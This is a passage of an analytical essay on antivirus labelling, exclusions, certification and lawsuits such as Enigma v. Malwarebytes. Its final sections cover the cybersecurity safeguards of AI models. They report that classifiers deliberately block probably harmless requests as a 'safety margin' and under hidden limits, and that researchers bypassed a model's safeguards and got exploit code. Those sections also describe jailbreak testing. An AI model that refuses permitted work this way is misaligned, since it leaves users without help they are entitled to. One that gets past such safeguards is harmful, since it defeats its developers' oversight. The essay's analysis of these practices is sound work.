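However, "on" may not mean the same thing on every computer. Microsoft's documentation for administrators lists audit mode as the default for computers outside its business security services, but a second table in the same document lists the default as off. Many computers enrolled in those services block by default. An administrator would do better to check the setting than to rely on these descriptions.

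The change provides some indirect evidence that users rarely alter defaults. Windows 10 users had been able to turn the feature on for more than a year, and Microsoft would have gained little by turning it on for them if most had already done so. But Microsoft did not say in its announcement how many had, only that the change would make it easier to keep computers performing well.

Defaults also affect test results. Goretsky pointed out that a product's score on the same files can vary greatly with its configuration, and that testers have to interpret warnings that a file is only "potentially" a threat. They could count such a warning as a detection, a miss or a false alarm. A laboratory that uses default settings, as AV-Comparatives did in its March 2026 malware test, is therefore partly testing which detections each vendor chose to leave off.

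### What an exclusion lets through

In a company, the administrator can override the scanner for everyone. Kaspersky's business product lets administrators build a "trusted zone" of files and programs. Kaspersky gives the example of Radmin, which the product may otherwise block. Administrators can also let employees keep their own lists of trusted files and programs.

Kaspersky's trusted zone contains two kinds of exception. A scan exclusion stops the product from scanning certain files, while listing a program as trusted stops the product from monitoring what that program does. Kaspersky will still catch a malicious file created by a trusted program, unless the administrator has also excluded the folder the file is in.

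The risk of an exclusion depends on how the administrator defines it. Kaspersky accepts a file's location, its hash or the name of a whole class, such as RemoteAdmin. An administrator who needs only Radmin but excludes the entire class also allows any other remote-control program that a thief might install. Excluding a hash is much safer, but someone has to update the exclusion whenever the program changes, and the scanner will still ignore a thief's copy if it is identical to the approved one.

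Attackers exploited antivirus exclusions on July 2, 2021. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) describes how criminals using the REvil ransomware used a flaw in Kaseya VSA, a remote-management product, to send a malicious update to the computers it managed. Kaseya required customers to exclude its program and working folders from antivirus scanning, so the attackers could deliver their first files to folders that were not scanned. The attack hit hundreds of businesses. The criminals claimed to have infected more than a million devices and offered to unlock them all for $70 million.

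Sophos reported that several antivirus products detected the attack despite the exclusions, and that its own ransomware protection ignored the exclusions and would stop the encryption of files anywhere on a protected drive. Sophos was advertising its product, but the principle is sound. An administrator who trusts a remote-management tool needs the scanner to leave the tool's files alone, but has no reason to let the tool encrypt the accounts department's documents.

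### Asking a vendor to change its verdict

An exclusion solves the problem for one customer, but the program's developer needs the vendor to change the verdict for everyone. Malwarebytes takes requests for reconsideration by email. People can use F-Secure's sample submission form to defend a program or to report one as unwanted. Microsoft also accepts submissions, and it advises administrators that they can allow a wrongly flagged file by its hash as a workaround.

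According to AppEsteem's *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference*, clearing a program's name "takes months of vendor-by-vendor dispute work". AppEsteem sells a way to avoid that work, so it has an interest in the claim, but NirSoft's and CoolSoft's experiences support the claim.

The company AppEsteem checks consumer software against a public list of requirements, which had 131 entries in August 2026. It certifies programs that meet all of them. Programs that break any of the 57 most serious requirements can be put on its list of "Deceptors", and antivirus products that use the list may block those programs without asking the user. AppEsteem gives both lists to antivirus vendors for free.

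Software makers pay for certification. AppEsteem's *Compliant Apps are Thriving Apps* lists prices of $1,000 or $1,300 a month for each program, with a six-month minimum, so the cheapest certification costs $6,000 at list price. It is valid only while the maker keeps paying for monitoring. A single review costs $700 but does not lead to certification. Certification had been free for about a year when AppEsteem (2018) announced that paid reviews would replace it. A maker that fixes its program can still get off the Deceptor list for free, but $6,000 for certification is a lot for someone who gives away a small utility.

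Public listing seems to change what companies do. AppEsteem's chief executive, Dennis Batchelder, told a columnist for The Washington Times (2018) that 42% of programs stayed deceptive when AppEsteem only informed their makers privately, compared with 5% when it listed them publicly. These are the company's own figures, and some of the other 95% disappeared from the market instead of improving.

The same columnist suggested that some people would see AppEsteem as a "pay-for-play" business. In July 2024 the Clean Software Alliance (2024), an industry group, objected that Batchelder also ran AMTSO, the testing standards body, and that AppEsteem had certified programs that broke its own rules. Antivirus vendors also have an incentive to agree with AppEsteem, because it tests their products. AppEsteem (2022) set the pass mark at 95% for blocking Deceptors and allowing certified programs.

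AppEsteem's *Here we go again* (2024) replied that the test was its own, not AMTSO's, and that vendors could dispute a result by explaining how their policies differed. It admitted missing one violation in a certified program, which had failed to tell users that they could not cancel the installation. That is evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for leniency. AppEsteem also accused the alliance of acting for Rise, a bundling network whose installers it had been calling out, and said that Rise's chief legal officer was the alliance's chief executive. Both sides therefore had money at stake. It is still reasonable to complain about a conflict of interest over AMTSO, because the person who led this standards body for testing also sold certificates, and one of those tests rewards vendors for honoring them.

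The alliance was also right that AppEsteem's rules go further than some vendors accept. In 2018 Batchelder said that the rules simply reflected the vendors' policies, and that their products would not flag a certified program as unwanted. By 2024 AppEsteem's goal for a new Deceptor rule was enforcement by vendors that together protect at least 60% of consumer PCs. It explained that several vendors ignored its bundling rules because they used bundlers to distribute their own antivirus products. AppEsteem also tells vendors to keep detecting a certified program if it breaks their own criteria, and asks only that they explain why.

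## Disputes and lawsuits over labels

A software maker that cannot persuade a vendor to change a verdict can put commercial pressure on the vendor or sue it. The outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on whether calling a program a "threat" is a statement of fact, which a court can judge true or false, or an opinion, which can be wrong without the vendor owing damages. The vendor's motive also matters if it used the label to take customers from a rival.

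### Softer labels without a lawsuit

Vendors have sometimes softened a verdict without a court order. The security company Sunbelt reclassified some programs from WhenU, an advertising company. In 2005 Microsoft's anti-spyware program changed its recommended action for Claria's advertising software from "quarantine" to "ignore". Newspapers had recently reported that Microsoft was in talks to buy Claria. Microsoft said it made the change to treat Claria like other companies with similar products, and it did not end up buying Claria.

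Microsoft's explanation may well have been true, since a vendor that reviews a program again can honestly reach a milder verdict, especially if the maker has improved it. But Microsoft avoided strict public definitions at the time, so outsiders could not check the new recommendation against a rule. They could see only that the recommendation had changed and that Microsoft had a possible financial reason to change it. The change mattered because many people accept the action a scanner recommends.

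Vendors also judge programs that compete with their own, so this kind of conflict can arise without a takeover. The longest lawsuit over a label began with such a judgment.

### A law written with parents in mind

In the United States, a vendor sued over a label can invoke Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Part A protects an online service that in good faith restricts access to material that it or its users consider obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Part B protects anyone who gives other people the technical means to restrict such material, and it does not mention good faith. Because this protection is an immunity, a judge can end a case without deciding whether the vendor labeled the program correctly.

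Congress was responding to two court decisions about online services. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not filter its users' posts, was not responsible for them. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was responsible for its users' posts because it did filter them. A company that removed some offensive material was therefore in a worse legal position than one that removed none. Congress reversed the Prodigy rule, mainly to encourage software that parents could use to block pornography. But it did not define "otherwise objectionable", so it was unclear whether the phrase covered an advertising toolbar.

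### Zango against Kaspersky

Zango offered free videos, games and music to people who installed one of its programs and accepted advertising while they browsed. Kaspersky's scanner classified the programs as adware, and Zango sued. The case was appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which considered for the first time whether Section 230 covers security software (*Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc*, 2009).

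Zango complained largely that users could not overrule Kaspersky's warnings. It alleged that Kaspersky's product showed a warning each time a Zango program tried to use the internet, and that the checkbox for making the user's answer permanent did not work. Someone installing a Zango program could click "Allow", but then saw a second warning that "write access is denied". Zango said that McAfee, Norton and Webroot also warned people about its programs but let them ignore the warning.

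Kaspersky had some reason to be suspicious of Zango. In November 2006 Zango had settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over allegedly deceptive practices. Zango did not admit wrongdoing, but the settlement required it to get express consent before installing its programs and to provide an effective way to remove them. Zango maintained that it did both. The two companies disagreed about how dangerous the programs were, and the judges did not have to decide who was right.

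The judges ruled for Kaspersky. Section 230 covers companies that provide filtering software and give many users access to a server, and they found that Kaspersky qualified because customers' scanners downloaded new malware definitions from its update servers. Part B of the section then protected "any action" Kaspersky took to supply the means of blocking, whether or not its customers could override a particular block. A customer who disliked the result could uninstall Kaspersky and buy a different scanner.

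Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the outcome but worried that a less honest company could use this immunity to "block content for anticompetitive purposes or merely at its malicious whim". His example was a web browser that secretly removed search results critical of the browser's maker or favorable to its competitors. Users can switch to another product only if they know about the blocking, so competition would not solve that problem. Kaspersky's lawyers told the court that the company's scanner warned users before it blocked anything, but conceded that the immunity did not depend on a warning.

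The decision was narrower than it first appeared, because the judges left two questions open: whether Zango's programs were "objectionable", and whether Part B requires good faith as Part A does. Zango had raised both arguments too late. Some of Kaspersky's supporters, including McAfee, Sunbelt and the Anti-Spyware Coalition, had asked the Ninth Circuit to protect vendors only when they blocked in good faith, a standard they presumably expected to meet.

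Vendors did not always need Section 230 immunity. Zango had also asked a court to stop PC Tools, another security company, from blocking its programs while their case continued. The judge refused, applying the ordinary test for such orders rather than Section 230.

### Enigma against Malwarebytes

Enigma Software Group sold SpyHunter 4, which looked for malware, and RegHunter 2, a privacy and optimization program. People could scan a computer with SpyHunter for free but had to buy the full version to remove what it found. Malwarebytes sold a competing scanner, and for eight years neither company flagged the other's programs.

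*Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, the most recent known ruling in the case, from the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly as Enigma alleges it. On October 5, 2016, Malwarebytes revised its criteria for potentially unwanted programs. Its scanner began to quarantine both Enigma products and list them as threats, and Enigma sued two days later. That December, Enigma offered its customers a "Countermeasure", an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products so that SpyHunter could run. Malwarebytes then blocked Enigma's websites and labeled them malicious.

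The companies gave different reasons for the original change. Malwarebytes called the programs "scareware" and said they presented harmless files and browser cookies as alarming problems so that people would pay. MediaPost's *Court Revives Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor* quotes Malwarebytes's accusation that Enigma "uses deceptive scare tactics". Enigma said the new criteria were a cover for retaliation. It had already sued Bleeping Computer, a software review website, alleging that it criticized Enigma's products in return for commissions on sales of Malwarebytes, and had subpoenaed Malwarebytes in that case.

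The dates are consistent with either a general policy or an effort to hurt Enigma, a competitor. In October 2016, Malwarebytes announced that it was getting "tougher" on unwanted programs, and it also applied the label to programs from PC Drivers Headquarters, which sued as well. That suggests a broader policy, but a company can adopt a reasonable policy partly because it will hurt a rival. Malwarebytes also bought AdwCleaner that month, and AdwCleaner began to flag Enigma's products only after the purchase. Malwarebytes may have been applying one standard to all its products, or using its new product against the same competitor.

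It is also debatable whether the websites were "malicious." Attackers try to disable security software, so a vendor has good reason to distrust a site that offers a program for doing that. But Enigma's customers chose to download the installer and wanted to use a product that Malwarebytes was blocking. Malwarebytes later stopped flagging the sites. Enigma took this as a concession, though a company may drop a block for other reasons.

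The courts have dealt with the case in stages:

| Date | Court | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | District court | Section 230 protects Malwarebytes; case dismissed |
| 2019 | Ninth Circuit, 2–1 | The immunity does not cover blocking a rival for anticompetitive reasons; case revived |
| 2020 | Supreme Court | Declined to review the 2019 decision |
| August 2021 | District court | The labels are opinions; case dismissed again |
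| June 2023 | Ninth Circuit, 2–1 | "Malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact; most of the case revived |
| June 6, 2024 | District court | The labels could be deceptive advertising; case continues |

In each of these decisions, the judges assumed that Enigma's factual allegations were true and considered whether the case should go forward. None found that Malwarebytes had labeled the programs falsely or acted out of spite. The June 2024 order, issued nearly eight years after Enigma sued, gave Malwarebytes 14 days to answer the complaint.

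### When the vendor is a rival

In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, district judge Edward Davila first dismissed the suit by following *Zango* closely, which he read as letting a vendor block whatever it considered objectionable. Judge Mary Schroeder rejected that reading in the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision, because Zango and Kaspersky had not been competitors and nobody in their case had properly argued about the limits of "objectionable".

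Schroeder relied on the purposes Congress had written into the law, which included preserving a competitive market and giving users more control over what they received. She reasoned that people who buy a scanner expect it to block things they don't want, and would not expect the vendor to block useful software to damage a competitor. Immunity for doing so would make people trust blocking software less.

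Enigma had also asked the court to limit "objectionable" to sexual or violent material and anything similar. The court refused and suggested that spam, malware and adware were close enough to harassment to count as objectionable, so vendors kept their immunity in most ordinary cases. In *Asurvio v. Malwarebytes* (2020), a district court found that the new exception did not apply because the software maker did not compete with Malwarebytes, so Malwarebytes remained immune.

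Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. The statute protects a provider that blocks material it "considers" objectionable, and it makes no exception for competitors. In Rawlinson's view, the majority was really objecting that Congress had written the law too broadly, which judges had no authority to fix. Malwarebytes took the same argument to the Supreme Court, asking whether federal courts could "derive an implied exception" for decisions allegedly "driven by anticompetitive animus", meaning hostility toward a competitor. The justices declined to hear the case.

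Rawlinson's reading fits the text of the law better, but Schroeder's fits the law's stated purposes better and avoids the result Fisher feared, in which a vendor could openly block rivals to win their customers. Schroeder's reading is difficult to apply, though, because a vendor's motive is as hard to observe as a software maker's. At this early stage, Enigma only had to allege a bad motive. Immunity is most valuable when it ends a weak case early, and a vendor sued by a competitor can now lose that benefit before anyone has tested the accusation.

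### Fact or opinion

Without immunity, Malwarebytes had to defend the labels themselves. Enigma's main claim was under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over false statements of fact in advertising, but not over opinions. In 2021 Davila ruled that all three labels ("malicious", "threat" and "potentially unwanted program") were opinions. Malwarebytes announced the dismissal as a "final ruling", but Enigma appealed again.

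In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the judges disagreed about how to separate opinions from statements of fact. They all relied on an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide gave products up to five stars, which the court in that case treated as an opinion because somebody had to choose the criteria. The guide also awarded a medal to manufacturers that followed federal manufacturing standards and had their labels certified by an approved laboratory. Anyone could check those conditions, so denying the medal to a company that met them could be a false statement of fact.

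Judge Richard Clifton, writing for the majority, thought "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims when a security company used them about a program. He reasoned that customers would probably understand them to mean that the company had found malware. Dictionaries define malware as software written to damage or disrupt a computer, and he thought investigators could establish whether a program fit that definition. He agreed that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a factual claim.

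Judge Patrick Bumatay thought all three labels were subjective, because software varies by degree and there is no measurable point at which it becomes a threat. Enigma had cited a glossary from the US standards institute NIST to show that "threat" had a settled meaning, but Bumatay counted at least 20 definitions of the word in it. He said adware can slow down a computer and expose private data, but users have often accepted its terms without noticing, and its revenue pays for free software. In his view, people could reasonably disagree about whether its maker had a "nefarious purpose", the phrase Clifton had used to describe malware.

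They also disagreed about what Malwarebytes had told its customers. Bumatay pointed out that Malwarebytes had called Enigma's websites malicious, not its programs, and that the Malwarebytes user guide explained that some items listed as threats were "not malicious". Clifton answered that the scanner treated unwanted programs as malware by default. Customers had also written to Enigma to ask why Malwarebytes was detecting its products as malware or an infection.

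Each judge was partly right. Security researchers can check whether a program contains a banking Trojan, and most would agree on how to do it. But "threat" can also loosely mean anything a user might want to remove. Malwarebytes used the word both ways, listing dangerous malware and allegedly pushy utilities under the same heading, and most customers won't read a user guide to learn which meaning applies. Clifton, however, was too confident that intent makes malware easy to verify. In a case about hacking tools, German judges required visible evidence of the developer's purpose, which is often missing for grayware.

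A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, inaccurately summarizes the ruling as holding that screening decisions "are verifiably false". The majority held only that two of the labels could be proved false, and Enigma would still have to prove that they were. Tushnet (2023) observes in *The fact/opinion divide* that courts seem more willing to find a checkable claim when a company criticizes a rival than when it praises itself. For example, a vendor may have to prove its claim that a competitor's scanner is malicious, even though calling its own scanner the best available would be treated as boasting.

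The decision gives vendors a reason to prefer vague labels. "Potentially unwanted" carries less legal risk than "malicious", but it gives an administrator less information. A label can still be both specific and legally safe if it describes the program's function. For example, a vendor that labels Radmin "remote administration" can easily prove that the label is accurate.

### The upgrade button

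A false advertising claim must also be about advertising, and Malwarebytes argued that a scan result is part of a product, not advertising. In *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, Tushnet (2024) reports that Judge Davila found this a close question but decided that Enigma had alleged enough to continue.

His reasons depended heavily on how Malwarebytes had designed its product. Malwarebytes offered a free trial, which Enigma described as a way to get people to buy the paid version. If someone had installed both companies' scanners, the Malwarebytes scan results listed Enigma's programs as threats, close to an "Upgrade Now" button for the paid version. Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints, and that customers had canceled orders and asked for refunds.

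Davila contrasted this with *New.net v. Lavasoft*, a 2004 case about free software that told users about programs secretly installed on their computers. Lavasoft had flagged software from New.net, a domain name company. The court compared Lavasoft's product to a magazine that reviews consumer goods. Lavasoft did not compete with New.net, and the judge found that its warnings were not commercial speech.

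Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objected in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that this reasoning would turn every warning in a free trial into an advertisement, including warnings about real viruses. The same label might also have a different legal status before and after a customer paid. Goldman compared offering such a trial to a publisher giving away an excerpt of a book in which the author criticizes a rival publisher.

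The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a true warning about a virus is not false advertising, whatever its legal category. The second describes a real oddity, but the circumstances in which people see a warning affect how they act on it. Malwarebytes had accused Enigma of frightening people into paying for a scanner, and Enigma was now accusing Malwarebytes of something similar. Goldman also acknowledged that free trials can scare people into upgrading, and called this one reason the industry is dubious.

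### Whether lawsuits change what vendors flag

Goldman (2023) predicted in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that vendors would become too cautious about flagging programs. After almost seven years, the parties were still arguing over whether the case should be dismissed. A profit-maximizing vendor will avoid such a fight by approving any doubtful program whose maker might sue, particularly if the maker can present itself as a competitor. Some of those programs will harm the vendor's customers.

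The threshold formula can include this effect. Suppose that blocking a program exposes the vendor to an expected legal cost, C_suit. If the case can drag on for years before anyone decides whether the label was accurate, the vendor pays this cost whether or not the program is harmful. It should then block only if

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false + C_suit

which gives a threshold of

**p > (C_false + C_suit) / (C_false + C_miss)**

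If a false alarm costs the vendor one unit and a miss costs ten, then without lawsuits, blocking a program lowers the vendor's expected cost when the probability that the program is harmful exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. An expected legal cost of three units per blocked program raises that threshold to 4/11, or 36%. A legal cost of ten units raises it to 100%, so the vendor would save nothing by blocking even a program it knew to be harmful.

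Enigma's argument fits the same formula. A vendor that blocks a rival may gain sales, which offset the cost of a false alarm. If the expected gain is one unit, the threshold falls from 9.1% to zero, and the vendor would profit from blocking any rival with even a slight chance of being harmful. Clifton described the conduct Enigma alleged as disparaging a competitor "for commercial advantage" through misleading statements of fact. When it announced the 2023 decision, Enigma Software Group (2023) also said its case was about both anticompetitive conduct and false advertising.

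Liability for false labels is therefore reasonable in principle, because it makes vendors consider harm to the developer that they could otherwise ignore. But an accurate vendor should be able to win quickly, and this case shows how hard that can be. *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help* (Goldman, 2021) noted that the second dismissal took two more years of litigation after the 2019 reversal. That dismissal didn't last either.

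ESET, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Internet Association and a group of cybersecurity law professors shared Goldman's concern about the 2019 ruling and filed briefs supporting Malwarebytes' request for a rehearing. Goldman was one of the professors and later helped with a brief to the Supreme Court, so he was commenting as a participant. ESET had a direct interest because it also flags unwanted programs and could face similar suits. The argument's most forceful advocates were therefore not neutral, though that doesn't make it wrong.

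The evidence that vendors have changed their behavior is much weaker than the argument. After the 2024 ruling, Goldman wrote that most vendors would probably never again label a competing security product malicious, a threat or a PUP. He presented this as conjecture and cited no vendor that had withdrawn a label. A useful test would check whether vendors flagged competitors' programs less often after 2019, relative to similar programs from other companies.

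Malwarebytes' own conduct doesn't settle the question. The company began flagging SpyHunter 5 two months after the program's release in June 2018, when the lawsuit was well under way. But Malwarebytes had won the first dismissal in November 2017 and had good reason to think it was immune. Its published criteria are still broad, but they govern the PUP label. Clifton's opinion left that label outside the false advertising claim, so Malwarebytes had less reason to change the criteria.

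### What helped vendors in court

Kaspersky and Malwarebytes did best when the company suing them was not a competitor. A vendor that flags a rival under new criteria can better answer suspicion about its motive if it can show that it applied the same criteria to other companies. It could also have an outside reviewer check its verdicts on direct rivals. None of these courts considered such an arrangement, but it would give the vendor better evidence of its motive than its own assurances.

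In 2021, Malwarebytes benefited from having published its criteria and let users override its verdicts. According to Malwarebytes, the court noted that users could read the company's reasons and "choose to quarantine or un-quarantine the detected program". Bumatay also treated the published criteria as evidence that the PUP label expressed a judgement. By 2024 this defense was less effective. Malwarebytes pointed to a web page explaining its terms, but Enigma replied that the explanation was not close to the alert. The Northern District of California found it too early to decide how well such disclosures worked. A short explanation in the alert itself would be harder to dismiss.

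An override also has to work. Enigma alleged that when users restored SpyHunter from quarantine, it was quarantined again the next time they opened it. Zango had made a similar complaint about Kaspersky's checkbox. Kaspersky still won, because its immunity did not depend on the user's choice. A vendor sued by a rival may no longer have that immunity.

Hedged wording also helped Malwarebytes, but only against part of Enigma's case. The Ninth Circuit rejected the false advertising claim over "potentially unwanted program" but let Enigma pursue a separate claim that Malwarebytes had wrongly interfered with its business. That claim also covers the scanner's blocking of installations, quarantining of programs and preselecting of them for deletion. A vendor that uses a mild label may therefore still have to defend removing the program.

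The placement of the upgrade button would be the easiest thing to change, and Davila gave it particular weight when he treated the labels as advertising. A vendor could show its verdict on a rival's product on a screen with no upgrade offer, though it would lose a few upgrade sales.

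## How AI developers sort dual-use requests

Publishing its criteria helped Malwarebytes in court, and AI developers have begun to publish theirs. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the kinds of cybersecurity request that its safety classifiers should block on Claude Fable 5, and explained why. OpenAI has described how its response to a request depends on how thoroughly it has checked the user.

### Anthropic's four categories

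Anthropic sorts requests mainly by whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer, and by how much harm an attacker could do with it.

| Category | Examples | Reason | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the harm could be very great | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) | Security professionals do this every day, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
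| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Defenders tend to use it more than attackers | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; taking malware apart to see how it works | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Some prohibited requests have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques such as evading antivirus software, but it blocks requests for help with them because the techniques could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. A tester therefore can't get Fable 5's help disguising a program to check whether a client's antivirus software would catch it.

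Anthropic thinks legitimate and harmful requests for high-risk dual-use work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Germany's constitutional court relied on the same distinction in the penetration tester's case. But a classifier cannot check whether a client has consented, so Fable 5's classifiers block requests from professionals as well as intruders.

Anthropic originally classified a search for security flaws as high-risk if it could turn up flaws that other widely available models could not find, and as low-risk otherwise. It argued that defenders usually gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, but that a model with a unique ability to find flaws could give attackers something new. Under this rule, a request could move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor had released a better model. The rule is also hard to apply, since nobody knows how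 well hidden a flaw is until somebody finds it. A classifier that checks the answer as well as the request has a better chance of judging this.

Remote-control software is as hard to sort into these categories as it was for antivirus vendors to classify. Anthropic prohibits help with remote access Trojans but counts general IT administration as benign. Suppose someone asks for a program that lets a technician run commands on company laptops. If they also want it to install silently and hide from the laptop's user, the program resembles Back Orifice, and there is good reason for a classifier to block the request. Without those features, the request could come from a help desk or from someone planning a refund scam. These classifiers would not cover a request for help with the scam itself, such as a script for the phone call, because Anthropic treats fraud without malware separately.

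### Why Fable 5 blocks harmless requests

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin covers much of the low-risk category.

The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past an AI's safeguards. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behavior, so a person who gets slightly past the line may reach only answers inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

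Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Missing a harmful request could therefore do more damage than with a weaker model, so the threshold formula justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm.

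Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also explains that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and expected to reduce false alarms later. Anthropic could have withheld the whole model until the classifiers improved, but it decided that most people would be better off with a model that sometimes refused harmless security questions than with no model.

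At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security or biology, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards would trigger for a security professional. If one session in 50 concerned security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

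SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic trained the new classifiers on harmful cybersecurity exchanges and on attacks that its automated testing systems generated. The company then paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Testers in one program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks.

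These tests are good evidence that the classifiers miss little, but unlike the antivirus laboratories' tests on clean files, they don't measure false alarms.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both models that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

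The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and it described the work as routine defense that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution. It still trained a stricter classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

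Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. If its account, which is only one side of the dispute, is accurate, the classifier disrupted ordinary programmers' work while keeping very little from attackers, who could get the same answers from other models. Anthropic also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to explain the stricter classifier as a response to danger alone. Anthropic may have needed to satisfy the government before it could offer the model again.

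### Visible and hidden limits

Anthropic argued at launch that a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than an outright refusal. It promised to tell users about every fallback, whether the request involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on another model's output).

Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on its use for developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic ended the secrecy in June 2026, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The company explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could release an invisible safeguard quickly and aim it more narrowly, with very few false alarms. Anthropic called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison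 thought it would be better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

Antivirus vendors gave CoolSoft's developer a similar reason for not explaining what triggered an alarm, but they did let people find out that an alarm had occurred. Users who don't know that a safeguard has intervened can't report an error, so Anthropic would have had trouble confirming that its hidden limits made very few mistakes. Those users also have no reason to try another company's model, an objection Judge Fisher had raised to secret blocking in the Zango case.

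Secrecy was harder to defend here because the limits apply to AI development, and Anthropic builds frontier models itself. Some of the people affected could be working for its competitors, and a hidden limit on their work invites the same suspicion about motive that Enigma raised against Malwarebytes. A visible limit doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets competitors see the restriction and object to it. According to Anthropic, the remaining limits cover a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many machines. These requests now fall back to the newer Opus 5.

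### Where Anthropic moved the line

In September 2026 Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as its leading public model and stopped sorting searches for flaws by difficulty. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that people can use the new model to find flaws but not to write exploits for them. The limits now resemble those that *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes for Anthropic's less capable Opus models.

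| Task | Fable 5, July 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | Fallback if other widely available models could not find them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | No separate rule | Fallback | May fall back |
| Writing exploits | Fallback | Fallback | May fall back |
| Penetration testing | Fallback | Fallback | May fall back |

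Source code is the text that programmers write, and a compiled program is the version that a computer runs. Anthropic does not explain why it treats them differently, but a likely reason is that companies have the source code of their own products, while an intruder often has only the compiled program. Having the source code would be only weak evidence of permission to examine it, since anyone can download the source code of many free programs, and a security team may want to check a product it bought without the code.

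Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would loosen the safeguards over time. With Fable 5.1, it said that people using its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the reduction came from allowing searches for hard-to-find flaws, which the classifiers had previously blocked on purpose. For example, if interventions fell from 100 to 40 and 30 of the 60 missing interventions were for these searches, users would benefit from all 60, but only the other 30 would show that the classifiers had become better at telling requests apart.

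There is also some evidence that accuracy improved. Anthropic said in its safety report that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The named categories are nearly the same for both models, and much of the remaining difference is in how sure the classifier must be that a request is safe.

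The two Opus models have different safeguards on other subjects. Opus 5 answers biology questions without any fallback, but Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Opus 5.5 also has limits on frontier model development, which Opus 5 does not have. Anthropic fairly consistently matches the strictness of its safeguards to what a model can do.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026. Anthropic lists the same fallback categories for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on its help page, and warns users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity even though the models can help with routine tasks. Its billing rules suggest that the classifiers also make more mistakes in cybersecurity. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in biology, distillation and frontier model development, but not in cybersecurity.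 In September it described the three charged categories as the ones with the lowest false-positive rates.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

If a developer knows whether a request comes from a professional or an intruder, its classifier can treat the two differently. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the risk of a dual-use ability depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to rely on objective checks, such as proof of identity, that it could increasingly automate.

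Anthropic was more selective at the time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. By the time Fable 5 came out in June, the number was about 200, according to SC Media.

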